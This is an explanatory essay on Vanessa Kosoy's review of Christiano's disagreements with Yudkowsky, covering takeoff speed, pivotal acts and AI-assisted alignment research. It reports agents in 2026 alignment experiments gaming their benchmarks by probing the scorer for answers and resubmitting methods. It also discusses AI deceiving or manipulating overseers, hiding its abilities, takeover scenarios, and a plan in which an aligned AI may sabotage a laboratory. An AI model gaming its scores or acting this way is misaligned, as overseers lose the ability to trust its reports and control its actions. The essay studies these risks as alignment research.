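# Vanessa Kosoy's Critical Review of Christiano's Disagreements with Yudkowsky

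## What did Kosoy review, and how does the review divide the dispute?

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that do what their designers intend, and especially of making sure that very capable ones do not turn against people. Researchers disagree about how hard the problem is and what kind of work would solve it. One of the longest-running disagreements is between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano. In December 2023, another researcher, Vanessa Kosoy, published a critical review of Christiano's side.

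Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that spent years looking for a mathematical theory of safe AI agents. Christiano has worked closer to ordinary machine learning. AI Impacts' *List of sources arguing for existential risk from AI* (2022) includes Christiano as a co-author of the 2016 paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and Yudkowsky through a series of debates from 2021. Christiano later founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which looks for ways to make an AI report what it knows in a project called "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK). Kosoy is a theorist from MIRI's circle with her own mathematical research programme.

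The exchange began in early June 2022, when Yudkowsky posted *AGI Ruin* (2022) on the web forum LessWrong. It lists 43 reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities at least as broad as a person's, will kill everyone. Its main argument is that people must get alignment right the first time they run a dangerously capable system, because a failure would leave nobody to try again, and that they must do so before a less careful group builds such a system anyway. Yudkowsky would settle for a powerful AI with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people. He thinks the problem can be solved in principle, and that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

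Christiano answered on 19 June with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), which lists 19 agreements and 27 disagreements, the latter "mostly stated without argument". Kosoy reviewed it on 27 December 2023 for LessWrong's annual review, in which users consider which posts have lasted after a year's delay. According to *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* (2024), the forum published 5,330 posts in 2022 and 168 of them reached the final vote. *AGI Ruin* came first and Christiano's reply third.

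### How much Christiano concedes

Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky on a lot. He thinks powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, and that the takeover may look like an abrupt coup with little opportunity for resistance. Once AI has a large impact on the world, he expects the world to change beyond recognition within years, possibly months, rather than decades. He does not count on a clear warning, or on people responding sensibly to one.

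Christiano also agrees with Yudkowsky on technical points. He accepts that training an AI to maximize a reward does not generally produce an AI that wants the reward, and that a sufficiently capable system with almost any aim would have a motive to perform well in training, since that preserves its influence. He adds that no current plan for alignment has a particularly high chance of working "without a lot of iteration and modification".

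The remaining disagreements are about the odds of disaster and how much people can learn before the dangerous moment arrives. Christiano accepts that the first critical try has to succeed, but he thinks Yudkowsky repeatedly goes further and assumes that earlier experiments teach nothing about alignment, which Christiano rejects. *AGI Ruin* does allow that weaker systems can yield "all sorts of information". Yudkowsky doubts whether the lessons will still hold for stronger systems, so even on this point the two differ by degree.

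### Prosers and Poets

Kosoy places the dispute on an axis that had no agreed name, and she calls the two sides "Prosers" and "Poets". "Proser" comes from prosaic alignment, which means aligning AI built with current machine-learning methods, without first finding a new theory of intelligence. Prosers tend to be optimistic, to trust experiment, and to expect a slow takeoff, in which capability grows smoothly on the way to transformative AI (AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did). Poets tend to be pessimistic, to want problems solved in theory before they appear in working systems, and to expect a fast takeoff with sudden jumps. Christiano is her example of a Proser, and she puts most people in the AI companies' safety groups with him. She counts herself a Poet and warns that her commentary is mostly critical for that reason.

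Kosoy qualifies these labels, writing that almost nobody thinks either experiments or theory developed in advance are worthless. Her description of a camp may also not fit a particular member. Naming camps can make a community tribal, and she hoped that such ridiculous names would do less damage.

Yudkowsky rejected his label anyway. He replied that he does not expect anyone to solve alignment either on paper or by adjusting systems weak enough to be safe, and that humanity should back off and augment human intelligence first. Kosoy then changed "typical Poet" to "sort-of Poet" in her text.

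His objection exposes a weakness in the axis, which groups together views on how likely disaster is, how sudden progress will be and what research is worth doing, although people can agree with a camp on one of these and not another. Yudkowsky gives the Poet's answer to the first two questions and neither camp's answer to the third. Kosoy also fits imperfectly. She believes in theory, especially her own, and she expects transformative AI later than either man does, which makes her more hopeful than Yudkowsky.

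The labels do less work in the review than her sorting of Christiano's 27 points, most of which she traces to three underlying disputes.

| Underlying dispute | Christiano's points | An example of what he claims |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff | 1, 2, 4–7, 9, 10 | AI will get gradually better at improving itself, with no crucial threshold |
| Prosaic alignment | 13–15, 17–21, 24 | Yudkowsky has not engaged with the most serious hopes for solving alignment |
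| Confidence and track record | 8–14, 20, 22, 23, 26 | Yudkowsky's certainty outruns his arguments |
| None of the three, but Kosoy responds | 3, 27 | Training for impressive results selects against AI that hides its abilities |
| No response | 16, 25 | Researchers can study deception by AI in advance |

Five points (9, 10, 13, 14 and 20) appear in two rows because Christiano often says both that a claim is probably wrong and that Yudkowsky holds it too firmly. Kosoy treats takeoff as the source of several other disputes. If progress is smooth, researchers will spend a long time with systems that resemble transformative ones, and experiments on those systems will be more useful.

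Kosoy does not list, quote or answer points 16 and 25. Both concern an AI that influences the people overseeing it. Yudkowsky had argued that many alignment problems will not appear until systems are already dangerous, and used deliberate deception of the programmers as his example. Christiano replies in point 16 that people can study deception ahead of time, and that they will die if they fail to solve it but can go on to study the other problems if they succeed. He concludes that Yudkowsky's argument hardly changes the overall odds.

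Point 25 is about persuasion. Yudkowsky seems to expect that any AI strong enough to stop others from building unaligned AI could also manipulate a human judge, so having AIs debate each other in front of one would be pointless. Christiano sees no reason for AI to become good at manipulation before it becomes good at research, since developers will train their systems mainly for research and build the tools around it. Leaving out these two points is awkward because several of Kosoy's own objections to prosaic alignment suppose an AI that behaves well until it matters, or that manipulates an overseer.

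### Confidence and track record

The remaining dispute, which Kosoy calls the metadebate, is over how much to trust Yudkowsky's judgement. Christiano says that Yudkowsky raises many good considerations but asserts much more than they support. He finds Yudkowsky unreasonably pessimistic about interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained network, and "mostly ignorant about the current state of the field". He also calls Yudkowsky "wildly overconfident" in claiming that AI minds will be thoroughly alien.

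Christiano thinks much of *AGI Ruin* rests on intuitions that Yudkowsky believes the past twenty years have confirmed. If the evidence supports those intuitions, Christiano argues, Yudkowsky should forecast better than people who lack them, and Christiano offers to compete on any questions Yudkowsky chooses. The intuitions might instead be like a mathematician's feeling that a theorem is true, which can come from having proved many similar ones. But mathematicians whose feelings conflict settle the matter by writing out proofs, and Christiano wants the equivalent here. He also complains that many of Yudkowsky's predictions can only be tested at some later stage of AI, which makes Yudkowsky's record impossible to assess.

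The failed forecast that Christiano does cite is about the Higgs boson, a particle that physicists expected to find as evidence for their account of mass. On 2 November 2009, Yudkowsky predicted on LessWrong that it would not show up. According to the thread *Eliezer apparently wrong about higgs boson*, he did not think modern physics had "its act sufficiently together" to predict that an undetected field is responsible for mass. Rolf Andreassen, a particle physicist, bet him $25 at even odds that evidence at the five-sigma level, the usual standard for a discovery, would appear in the 2014 edition of the *Review of Particle Physics*. It did, and the *Bets Registry* kept by gwern, Yudkowsky and colleagues records Yudkowsky's loss.

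One commenter in the Higgs thread thought Yudkowsky's bet against the Higgs should hardly count, since physics is not his field and he had only bet at even odds. Stephen Hawking also bet against the Higgs. One small bet is weak evidence about Yudkowsky's calibration, but his reason for making it deserves more weight. He had judged a mature science less competent than it turned out to be, and *AGI Ruin* relies on a similar judgement when it says that the AI safety field makes no real progress and could not recognize progress if it happened.

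Christiano mentions the Higgs forecast along with Yudkowsky's old view that real AI would come from a small group rather than a large industry, but does not call that view a failure.

The two men have since had one result on AI itself, and it went the other way. In November 2021 they looked for questions on which their views gave different odds, and found few that would resolve in time to be useful. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) sets out the one they chose, which was whether an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, by 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8%, Yudkowsky above 16%. The score depends on the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the outcome that occurred. A gold would earn Yudkowsky log₂(0.16/0.08), or one bit, which doubles his weight relative to Christiano's. No gold would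 earn Christiano log₂(0.92/0.84), about an eighth of a bit.

In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, as Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reported, and Christiano confirmed that the question had resolved to yes. So Yudkowsky won the kind of test Christiano had asked for, but it was a small win. Both men had thought a gold unlikely, and Christiano had written that neither had thought about the question very carefully. He had also said in advance that a gold without the hardest problems would change his view less, and that is roughly what happened. According to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), both systems solved the same five of the six problems, none harder than what AI could already do, and missed the sixth, which was much harder.

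Kosoy wrote before that result and is "quite sympathetic" to Christiano's charge. She calls the Higgs forecast "incredibly biased" and says that in 2009 she would have been almost certain of the discovery. She agrees that Yudkowsky makes many confident claims with only vague arguments. But Prosers also often seem overconfident to her, usually in the opposite direction, though Christiano less so than most.

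She also thinks Christiano passes over an argument she credits to Yudkowsky. If a rocket's designers have overlooked something important, the oversight is far more likely to blow up the rocket than to improve its fuel efficiency. Likewise, a future in which people flourish is a narrow target, so ignorance about AI lowers the chance of hitting it. Kosoy thinks Christiano's post, and Proser writing generally, lack a sense of alarm. She compares the present course to a company that plans to set off a supernova near the solar system and promises, without understanding the theory, to steer the blast away from Earth. She concludes that developers should stop advancing AI capabilities and think first.

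The rocket argument works well against anyone who takes comfort from uncertainty, but it is weaker as a defence of Yudkowsky. Christiano holds that there are several routes to alignment, any of which might be enough, and that later researchers can repair the faults they find in a design. If he is right about either, success is more likely than the analogy with a single launch suggests. Even if the analogy holds completely, it gives only a reason to be very worried, which is all Kosoy takes from it. Justifying near-certainty of death would require a positive argument that the available designs will fail.

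Kosoy sides outright with Christiano on two further points. *AGI Ruin* reports that MIRI tried and failed to find a coherent formula for corrigibility, the property of an AI that lets people correct it or shut it down. Christiano answers that society has spent very little effort on alignment, and that MIRI would probably also fail at most of the problems that established research fields routinely solve, so its failure is weak evidence that corrigibility cannot work. Kosoy agrees, though she has a stake in the question because she expects her own research to solve some of what MIRI could not. She remains pessimistic about corrigibility in particular.

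The other point is Yudkowsky's claim that nobody else could have written his list and that humanity therefore "has only one gamepiece", which Kosoy calls quite overstated. Christiano counts at least ten difficulties of the same type and severity in ARC's report on ELK, about half of them absent from Yudkowsky's list. In the comments under *AGI Ruin*, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger listed five more off the top of his head. Yudkowsky urged him to turn them into a post, but said he himself had been trying to list more central difficulties.

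Some people whose silence Yudkowsky took as inability may have been reluctant to speak publicly. One commenter on Christiano's reply had written a list of disagreements with *AGI Ruin* when it came out but never posted it, and found that it largely matched Christiano's. Yudkowsky asked "Why privately?!" in response.

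## Will AI progress come in a sudden jump?

Christiano expects AI to improve in many small steps until it becomes transformative. He expects each step to find wide use in the economy and spread to several developers before the next one arrives. Yudkowsky expects a more erratic path, in which important advances may have little economic effect and one system can pull far ahead of the rest.

Kosoy puts this crux first because she thinks other disagreements follow from it. A fast takeoff would leave researchers without time to learn from systems close to transformative AI. It could also make the first transformative AI far more capable than anything else in the world, so that its actions would decide the future. Kosoy notes that in this winner-take-all scenario, the winner would be the AI and not its creator.

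"Slow" here describes the shape of the curve, and Christiano's slow takeoff is still fast by ordinary standards. He sees no strong technological hurdle around human level, and in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* he writes that AI could go from doing a tiny share of the world's intellectual work to doing most of it within a few years. In his essay *Takeoff Speeds*, which he and Yudkowsky debated in September 2021, he argues under the heading "Slower takeoff means faster progress" that if powerful AI arrives gradually, weaker AI will already be speeding up the world before then.

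Christiano isn't certain either. In a forum exchange with Kosoy before her review, he gave about a 30% chance to a fast takeoff, which he defined as the world economy doubling in one year without first having doubled over four years. He gave a 10–20% chance to the more extreme scenario that Yudkowsky imagines.

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree most clearly about AI that does AI research. When they debated in writing how to measure progress toward it, Christiano proposed treating "make further AI progress, without human input" as a task like any other, one that systems will gradually get better at. Yudkowsky thinks progress will suddenly take off at some high level, as it did when humans emerged from earlier hominids. Christiano thinks this analogy is poorly applied. He argues that developers train their systems continuously as intelligence rises, so nothing in current methods requires a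 leap from low intelligence to high. He also expects that well before any AI can build nanotechnology and overpower everyone, less capable systems will either have killed people in "more boring ways" or have transformed research.

### Missing ingredients

One of Kosoy's two reasons for taking a fairly fast takeoff seriously is that her theoretical work has led her to several algorithmic properties that humans seem to have and current AI lacks. Prosers expect most of the remaining progress to come from bigger versions of existing techniques, plus many minor improvements. Kosoy thinks developers will need qualitatively new ideas, and that progress will speed up sharply when they find them.

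Kosoy deliberately leaves the properties unnamed. In the earlier exchange with Christiano, she also withheld her technical reasons, saying that discussing them publicly might do more harm than good. The precaution is reasonable, but it means nobody else can check the argument or tell whether AI has acquired any of these properties since 2023.

The argument also implies that transformative AI will take longer to arrive, because people have to discover the missing ideas first. Kosoy therefore expects it later than either Christiano or Yudkowsky does. If her argument is right, there is less reason to worry about the next few years and more reason to worry about a surprise after them.

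Even if AI needs new ideas, they may not cause sudden jumps. Kosoy thinks the first version of a new technology is often only slightly better than the old one, because turning an idea into a working product takes a lot of detailed work. She expects new ideas to change the rate of progress more often than they cause a jump. Another participant in the exchange doubted that new ideas would even change the rate, citing Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip at regular intervals. Engineers had to keep finding new techniques as old ones stopped working, but the trend stayed roughly steady.

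AI has a similar history so far. According to *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), the industry has talked about "scaling" ever since GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, but what it scales has kept changing. It first scaled model size, computing power, and the amount and quality of data, and later reinforcement learning (training by reward) and the time a model spends reasoning before it answers. So AI has not progressed simply by doing more of the same, which supports Kosoy's view. But the changes of method have not yet brought the kind of break that Yudkowsky expects.

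Christiano's general rule is that progress is smooth in crowded fields because many people are competing to make each small gain. Kosoy further objects that the rule depends on where one draws the boundary of a field. When the Wright brothers built their aeroplane, few people were working on heavier-than-air flight, but many had worked on flight more broadly, including balloons and airships. If a small group reached transformative AI through some new technique, a defender of the rule could always say afterwards that the technique had been an uncrowded field. Christiano replied that his prediction is more definite. He thinks an uncrowded technology rarely overtakes the best existing one quickly and by surprise at a task people care a lot about.

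### Self-improvement and the two curves

Kosoy's other reason is recursive self-improvement. Christiano argues in point 4 that AI will improve itself by doing research much as humans do, and will get better at this gradually. In his view, when AI first contributes substantially, humans will still be making progress at an ordinary pace and the AI will be no better at research than they are, so the feedback will build up slowly. This argument assumes that making AI good at improving AI is no different from making it good at anything else. Kosoy has theoretical models that suggest it is different. She thinks developers might give AI a powerful ability to improve itself while it is still unremarkable in other respects, and that this ability would then drive all further progress.

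She states the difference as a mathematical model, starting from one that Christiano had used. Let x stand for the level of AI capability and t for time. Christiano's model is

dx/dt = x²

which means that capability grows in proportion to its own square. The solution is x = 1/(T − t), where the starting level fixes the date T. This curve is a hyperbola. It never jumps, yet it becomes infinite at T. Exponential growth (dx/dt = x) also speeds up, but never becomes infinite. Metaculus' *Hyperbolic takeoff* gives the general form, dx/dt = r·x^(1+B), in which r sets the speed and B the degree of acceleration. Any B above zero leads to infinity in a finite time. No real quantity becomes infinite, so T is better read as the date by which the model must have broken down.

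Christiano also suggested modeling a change of technology with two curves. The new technology starts out worse than the old one and improves along its own smooth curve, and the state of the art at any moment is whichever curve is higher. The state of the art therefore doesn't jump when the curves cross, though its rate of improvement may change. Kosoy uses a hyperbola for each curve. The old technology's curve represents AI that helps research in mundane ways, for instance as a tool for programmers, and the new one represents AI designed from the start to improve itself.

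To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose the old curve is 1/(20 − t) and the new one is 1/(5(12 − t)). These correspond to r = 1 and r = 5, with B = 1 for both.

| Time | Old curve | New curve | State of the art |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.017 | 0.050 |
| 5 | 0.067 | 0.029 | 0.067 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 11 | 0.111 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 11.5 | 0.118 | 0.400 | 0.400 |

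Until time 10, anyone extrapolating from the best available systems would expect the curve to become infinite at time 20. At time 10 the curves cross, and the slope jumps from 0.01 to 0.05. The curve now becomes infinite at time 12, so the time left has fallen from 10 units to 2. Both changes are fivefold because r is five times larger on the new curve. The time left on a curve of this kind is 1/(r·x), so multiplying r by five at the same capability divides the time left by five.

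The model shows that smooth progress in the past does not rule out a sudden acceleration, even under Christiano's own assumptions about how technologies replace each other. It does not show that the second curve exists, that it is five times steeper, or that it crosses the first before AI is already transformative. Those claims rest on theoretical models that Kosoy mentions but does not present. The model also treats the two curves as growing independently, whereas real developers would use their best existing AI to work on the new kind, which would help the new curve catch up sooner.

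Christiano's best reply to Kosoy is that in large fields, people usually notice a new technology and invest heavily in it before it overtakes the old one, so they have plenty of data by then. In the table, someone who measured the new approach at times 0 and 5 could work out roughly when it would overtake the old one. Kosoy thinks there may be less warning with AI, because the step from idea to working product is shorter in software than in most industries, and a dangerous AI could skip much of what remains, such as a user interface or compatibility with other programs.

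### Do scaling laws make progress smooth?

A commenter on Kosoy's review thought she and Christiano were mixing up two questions. The commenter expects gradual improvement until AI can do research on its own, and then a possible jump to superintelligence within months. Until then, hardware and investment hold progress back, and both change slowly. Afterward, AIs doing research can think much faster than human researchers and get far more out of the same hardware. On this view, both Christiano and Yudkowsky could be right, Christiano about the years before AI can do its own research and Yudkowsky about the year after.

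The commenter argued for smooth progress before the threshold from scaling laws, which are formulas for how a model's prediction error falls as developers add computing power and data. Another commenter denied that these laws imply a slow takeoff, because the smooth curve may be a property of the text that the models learn from, in which case it might not hold for longer tasks or other kinds of task. A third pointed out that different neural network designs follow separate curves. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, do much better than older designs with the same computing power, and a later design might likewise do much better than transformers.

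The first commenter replied that, among five modern language models of different designs, the computing power needed to reach a given error varied only about sixfold. Switching designs would then be like getting up to six times as much hardware, which is a large gain but not a revolutionary one. The commenter admitted that this was probably "mostly selection effect", since researchers publish scaling curves for designs that do well. The comparison also can't include designs that nobody has invented yet.

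The 2026 essay *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* further weakens the argument based on these laws. It finds clear laws only for how a model's error on held-out data depends on its size and the amount of training data, when all the data come from one fixed source. The laws don't cover reinforcement learning or longer reasoning, although recent progress has relied on both. Scaling laws are good evidence that one ingredient of AI improves smoothly, but they can't show what happens when AI takes over AI research.

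### Faster progress and sudden progress

Yudkowsky won the bet on the International Mathematical Olympiad, which was the two men's only formal test of their expectations about AI. Christiano had said in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* that if an AI won a gold medal, he might raise his estimated probability of a hard (fast) takeoff from 30% to 50%, and of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%.

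He had also warned that the bet would be weak evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded areas, because few people had invested in AI that proves theorems. But the winning systems did not come from that small field. In *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, Willison quotes OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, who said the company's system was an experimental language model that did not rely on a narrow method built for the task. It wrote its proofs in ordinary language, without tools or internet access. Language models were among the most crowded areas of AI, so the result is slightly stronger evidence against Christiano's forecast than he had allowed. It is still poor evidence of a jump, given Epoch AI's verdict on how hard the solved problems were and the silver-medal standard another AI had reached a year earlier.

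Yudkowsky had proposed other tests, each an event he thought more likely under Christiano's view than under his own. They included the world economy doubling within four years before the world ends, and a developer spending $10 trillion to train one model. Christiano was willing to bet on fast economic growth, but he did not expect the $10 trillion model until after people had faced the risk from misaligned AI. Growth is more central to the dispute than a mathematics contest is, but Yudkowsky could collect on a growth bet only once the end of the world looked close.

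A speed-up in AI progress would not by itself show whether Christiano's single curve or Kosoy's pair of curves is the better model, because both predict acceleration. In the invented example, the slope of the old curve doubles between time 0 and about time 6, well before the new curve matters. Kosoy's model differs in predicting that the rate changes abruptly, and comparing one period with another cannot show whether the change was abrupt.

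The evidence is thin, but AI progress so far fits Christiano's account better than Yudkowsky's. This evidence is much less useful for judging Kosoy's argument or the commenter's, because both allow for smooth progress until AI can do most of the research itself.

### Pivotal acts and defense systems

The shape of takeoff also affects what people should do with the first aligned AI. Yudkowsky proposes a pivotal act, a decisive action by an aligned AI that stops others from building unaligned AI. His best-known illustration is an AI that melts all GPUs, the chips developers use to train their models.

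Christiano rejects the idea in points 5 and 6. He argues that no single act has to be decisive, because aligned AI could lower the risk in many smaller ways, such as advancing alignment research, demonstrating the danger convincingly, or using up the opportunities that an unaligned AI would need for explosive growth. An AI company strong enough to take away the world's powerful computers could also dictate a new world order, and governments would rightly see it as a threat to their existence. He thinks Yudkowsky underestimates how strongly they would respond. Persuading governments to restrict AI by ordinary political means would be an unusual success, but Christiano puts its chances well above the overall odds Yudkowsky gives for humanity's survival.

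*Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* makes a similar case for spreading the work over many people and institutions, which requires more coordination but involves less extreme risk. Both proposals need time, because smaller contributions would have little chance to add up if one AI went from ordinary to overwhelming in a few weeks. Kosoy complained in an April 2024 note that critics of pivotal acts tend to assume a slow takeoff with several powerful actors, and so do not say what anyone should do if that assumption is wrong.

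Kosoy shares some of Christiano's dislike of the term, which she thinks carries too many assumptions and invites unproductive political arguments. She prefers "AI defense system", meaning any use of aligned AI to protect the world from unaligned AI. This phrase leaves open whether the protection comes from one act or from continuing work by many parties.

Her 2024 note sketches how a single project with a superintelligent AI might behave without making everyone its enemy. It would promise that nobody would predictably regret having supported it, or having failed to oppose it. It would obey international law, use superhuman persuasion only to argue for true conclusions by valid means, and avoid upsetting the balance of power between states. But it could break any law if absolutely necessary to prevent a catastrophe on the scale of a nuclear war. Kosoy's example is sabotaging a laboratory about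 to build an AI that would kill millions, when persuasion has failed and the authorities will not act in time.

One commenter asked how the project could know it was in a world where a single actor can take control, and worried about plans that help slightly in such a world but do great harm in any other. Kosoy answered that the project would not have to know this in advance, as long as it knew that its AI was aligned. Her rules make the plan less destructive than melting every GPU, but the project itself would judge when the exception for catastrophes applies. A government would still have much the same reason to fear the project that Christiano gives in point 6.

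Kosoy's plan also requires a different kind of AI from the corrigible system in Yudkowsky's example. MIRI's version would far exceed human ability in a few areas, such as designing tiny machines, but stay confined to them, because MIRI expected a restricted AI to be easier to align. Kosoy disagrees with both Yudkowsky and Christiano and thinks value learning is more promising. In value learning, the AI works out what people value and pursues that directly, so its designers can ask it for good plans within general rules instead of specifying a narrow task. She believes this would make a full superintelligence easier to align than a restricted one. But if an AI learns the wrong values and is not corrigible, it may not let anyone fix the mistake.

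She wants a great deal of evidence before anyone takes that risk. In a comment speaking for herself and her research group, CORAL, she says she hopes to build a superintelligence from her own theory once the theory is much more developed and researchers have tested its assumptions mathematically and on scaled-down models. She would also wait for stronger proof unless that had become infeasible because other projects were about to produce an unaligned superintelligence and refused to pause. She would support a global moratorium that also bound her group. In a fast takeoff, though, the other projects might look ordinary until very shortly before they succeeded, and her group would have little time to recognize that waiting had become infeasible.

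## Can AI speed up alignment research enough to matter?

A sudden acceleration in AI research would be less dangerous if the same systems also accelerated alignment research. In point 7 of *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano argues that AI will first help research in small ways, by suggesting ideas, spotting problems with them and proposing changes, well before it can double the pace of AI research. By the time it can, he thinks it will also greatly accelerate alignment research. Self-improvement would then bring forward both the danger and the means of dealing with it, so it would not by itself push the world quickly into a lethal situation. Christiano concedes that this doesn't make the problem go away, since if humans can't solve alignment, it is fair to ask why AIs would.

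Kosoy calls the step from AI research to alignment research "by no means obvious", because formal objectives may be much easier to specify for AI research. A formal objective lets developers score an AI's attempts automatically and use the scores to train it. For example, developers can time code to check whether it runs faster, but they have no equivalent way to measure whether an AI will stay honest once it has power.

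Kosoy's objection is compatible with AI helping alignment research a great deal. The objection is only that alignment research may not speed up as much as AI research, and alignment has to be solved before dangerous AI arrives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that at today's pace dangerous AI is ten years away and a solution to alignment is eight years away. If AI makes both kinds of research four times faster, the solution still comes first, after two years rather than two and a half. If AI research goes four times faster but alignment research only twice as fast, dangerous AI still arrives after two and a half years, but the solution takes four and comes too late.

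Christiano's condition may be close to holding at the AI company Anthropic. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates that capabilities there are advancing about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). AI has also begun doing alignment research, so there is now some evidence on how this work compares with its work on capabilities.

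### Alignment work that a benchmark can score

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, described an experiment in which nine agents running Anthropic's Claude worked on an open alignment problem. The problem is to train a strong model using only the judgements of a weaker one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI that is smarter than they are. The score is the "performance gap recovered":

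PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Here "teacher" is the weak model's accuracy, "student" is the accuracy of the strong model trained on the weak model's labels, and "ceiling" is the strong model's accuracy when trained on correct labels. A score of 0 means the strong model did no better than the weak one, and 1 means it did as well as it would have with correct labels.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents proposed their own ideas, ran experiments and shared findings on a forum. They reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

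The methods worked less well elsewhere. The best one carried over to mathematics and coding problems, but another failed on coding. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on a production model, the gain was half a point, which was within the noise. They suspected that the signals they had drawn from the model were not good enough, rather than that the method was hopeless.

The agents also cheated in ways that no researcher had predicted. On the mathematics problems, they noticed that the most common answer was often right, which let them ignore the weak teacher. They extracted correct answers from the scoring system by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. A numerical target made the work easy to automate, but the agents could raise their score without solving the problem.

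In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested AI agents on ten alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). Teams of five agents devised training methods for small open models and had up to 48 hours to improve their scores. The researchers rejected any method that significantly damaged a model's general abilities. For all ten failures, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

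For comparison, 28 safety researchers each had up to eight hours to devise a method. Their ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the humans had to submit an idea without testing and revising it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. They also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly resubmitting the same method to try to get a higher score by chance.

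One of their experiments comes close to Christiano's picture of AI helping to align its successors. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours devising training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable and had already received some alignment training. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training.

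These results support Christiano's claim that AI can do useful alignment research before it is overwhelmingly powerful, but they don't show that alignment will keep pace with capability. Chen and colleagues chose failures that public benchmarks already measure, and left out problems where people have trouble judging success. They warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability because feedback on capability is easier to get, which is very close to Kosoy's objection.

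AI's advances in mathematics also came where success is easy to check. When an AI writes a proof in a formal language, a computer program can accept or reject each step, however persuasive it sounds. Such proofs are strong evidence of what AI can do once people have stated precisely what they want, but much of the difficulty in alignment is stating that precisely.

### Alignment work that needs judgement

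METR has tested AI on both kinds of work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reports that the abilities AI needs for AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives two examples. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

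The failure at designing evaluations is especially relevant because humans supplied the evaluations in both Claude experiments. Wen and colleagues think the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from ideas and experiments to designing measures on which agents can improve their scores without gaming them. This limits how much AI can speed up the research as a whole. If designing the measure takes half of a project's time and AI does the other half instantly, the project goes only twice as fast.

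*Aligning Autoresearch*, published in October 2026, found that humans still play a pivotal role when AI agents create benchmarks, particularly in coming up with ideas. In the August experiments, starting agents from a human idea did not improve their results, but those agents already had benchmarks to aim at, whereas the agents in the October study had to create them. The October study also found that agents were poor at locating metric gaming in research, so AI isn't yet a reliable substitute for human reviewers either.

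*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, gives a reason to expect this gap. It distinguishes "crisp" tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from "fuzzy" ones, on which experts may reasonably disagree, and argues that fuzzy tasks are more common in alignment research than in capabilities research. Capabilities researchers can train a model, measure it and adjust. Alignment researchers can't safely test a powerful AI in situations where it could do serious harm, so they have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests, and judge how much those reveal.

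The gap between alignment and capabilities research is one of degree. Capabilities researchers also have to decide which new directions are worth pursuing, and it is hard to train AI by reward to make that decision. If AI's weak judgement slows both fields, alignment may fall behind by less than Kosoy's objection suggests. But the crisp part of capabilities research could still get far ahead in the meantime.

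An AI might also do badly at fuzzy work on purpose. In point 3, Christiano criticizes Yudkowsky's scenarios in which AI conceals its abilities while it waits to cause trouble. He argues that developers constantly train AI to do impressive things, which selects strongly against systems that hold back. He therefore expects people to see an AI do something slightly less impressive before any AI can develop nanotechnology.

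Kosoy replies that this depends on how developers build the system. If they train an AI in a field with plenty of data and then use it in one with little, it could deliberately fail in the second. Training that never scores work in the second field puts no direct pressure on the AI to do it well. Christiano's argument is therefore strong for coding and much weaker for, say, judging whether a safety argument is sound. The poor performance METR found could be deliberate, but it could also come from too little relevant training, and low scores alone can't show which.

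### Can people check the work?

AI could still be useful for alignment if people can recognize good work. Yudkowsky doubts that humans could verify an AI's contributions to alignment research. Christiano answers in point 19 that checking is much easier than inventing in virtually every field. Kosoy agrees and criticizes Yudkowsky for not acknowledging this, though she sees major challenges in building a foolproof method based on checking.

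So far the experiments support Christiano on this point. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have spent inventing them. They expect understanding and verifying to get harder if developers train agents only for results. Bowkis and colleagues add that training an AI to win human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. A reviewer who is good at catching a colleague's errors may therefore be worse at catching an AI's.

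Christiano hopes to make checking easier by dividing the work. In point 15 he predicts that early transformative AI will learn small tasks with quick feedback and combine those skills in large projects. Factored cognition applies the same idea to oversight by splitting a task into small steps. Each human overseer checks one step and sees only a few lines, so an AI has fewer ways to manipulate them.

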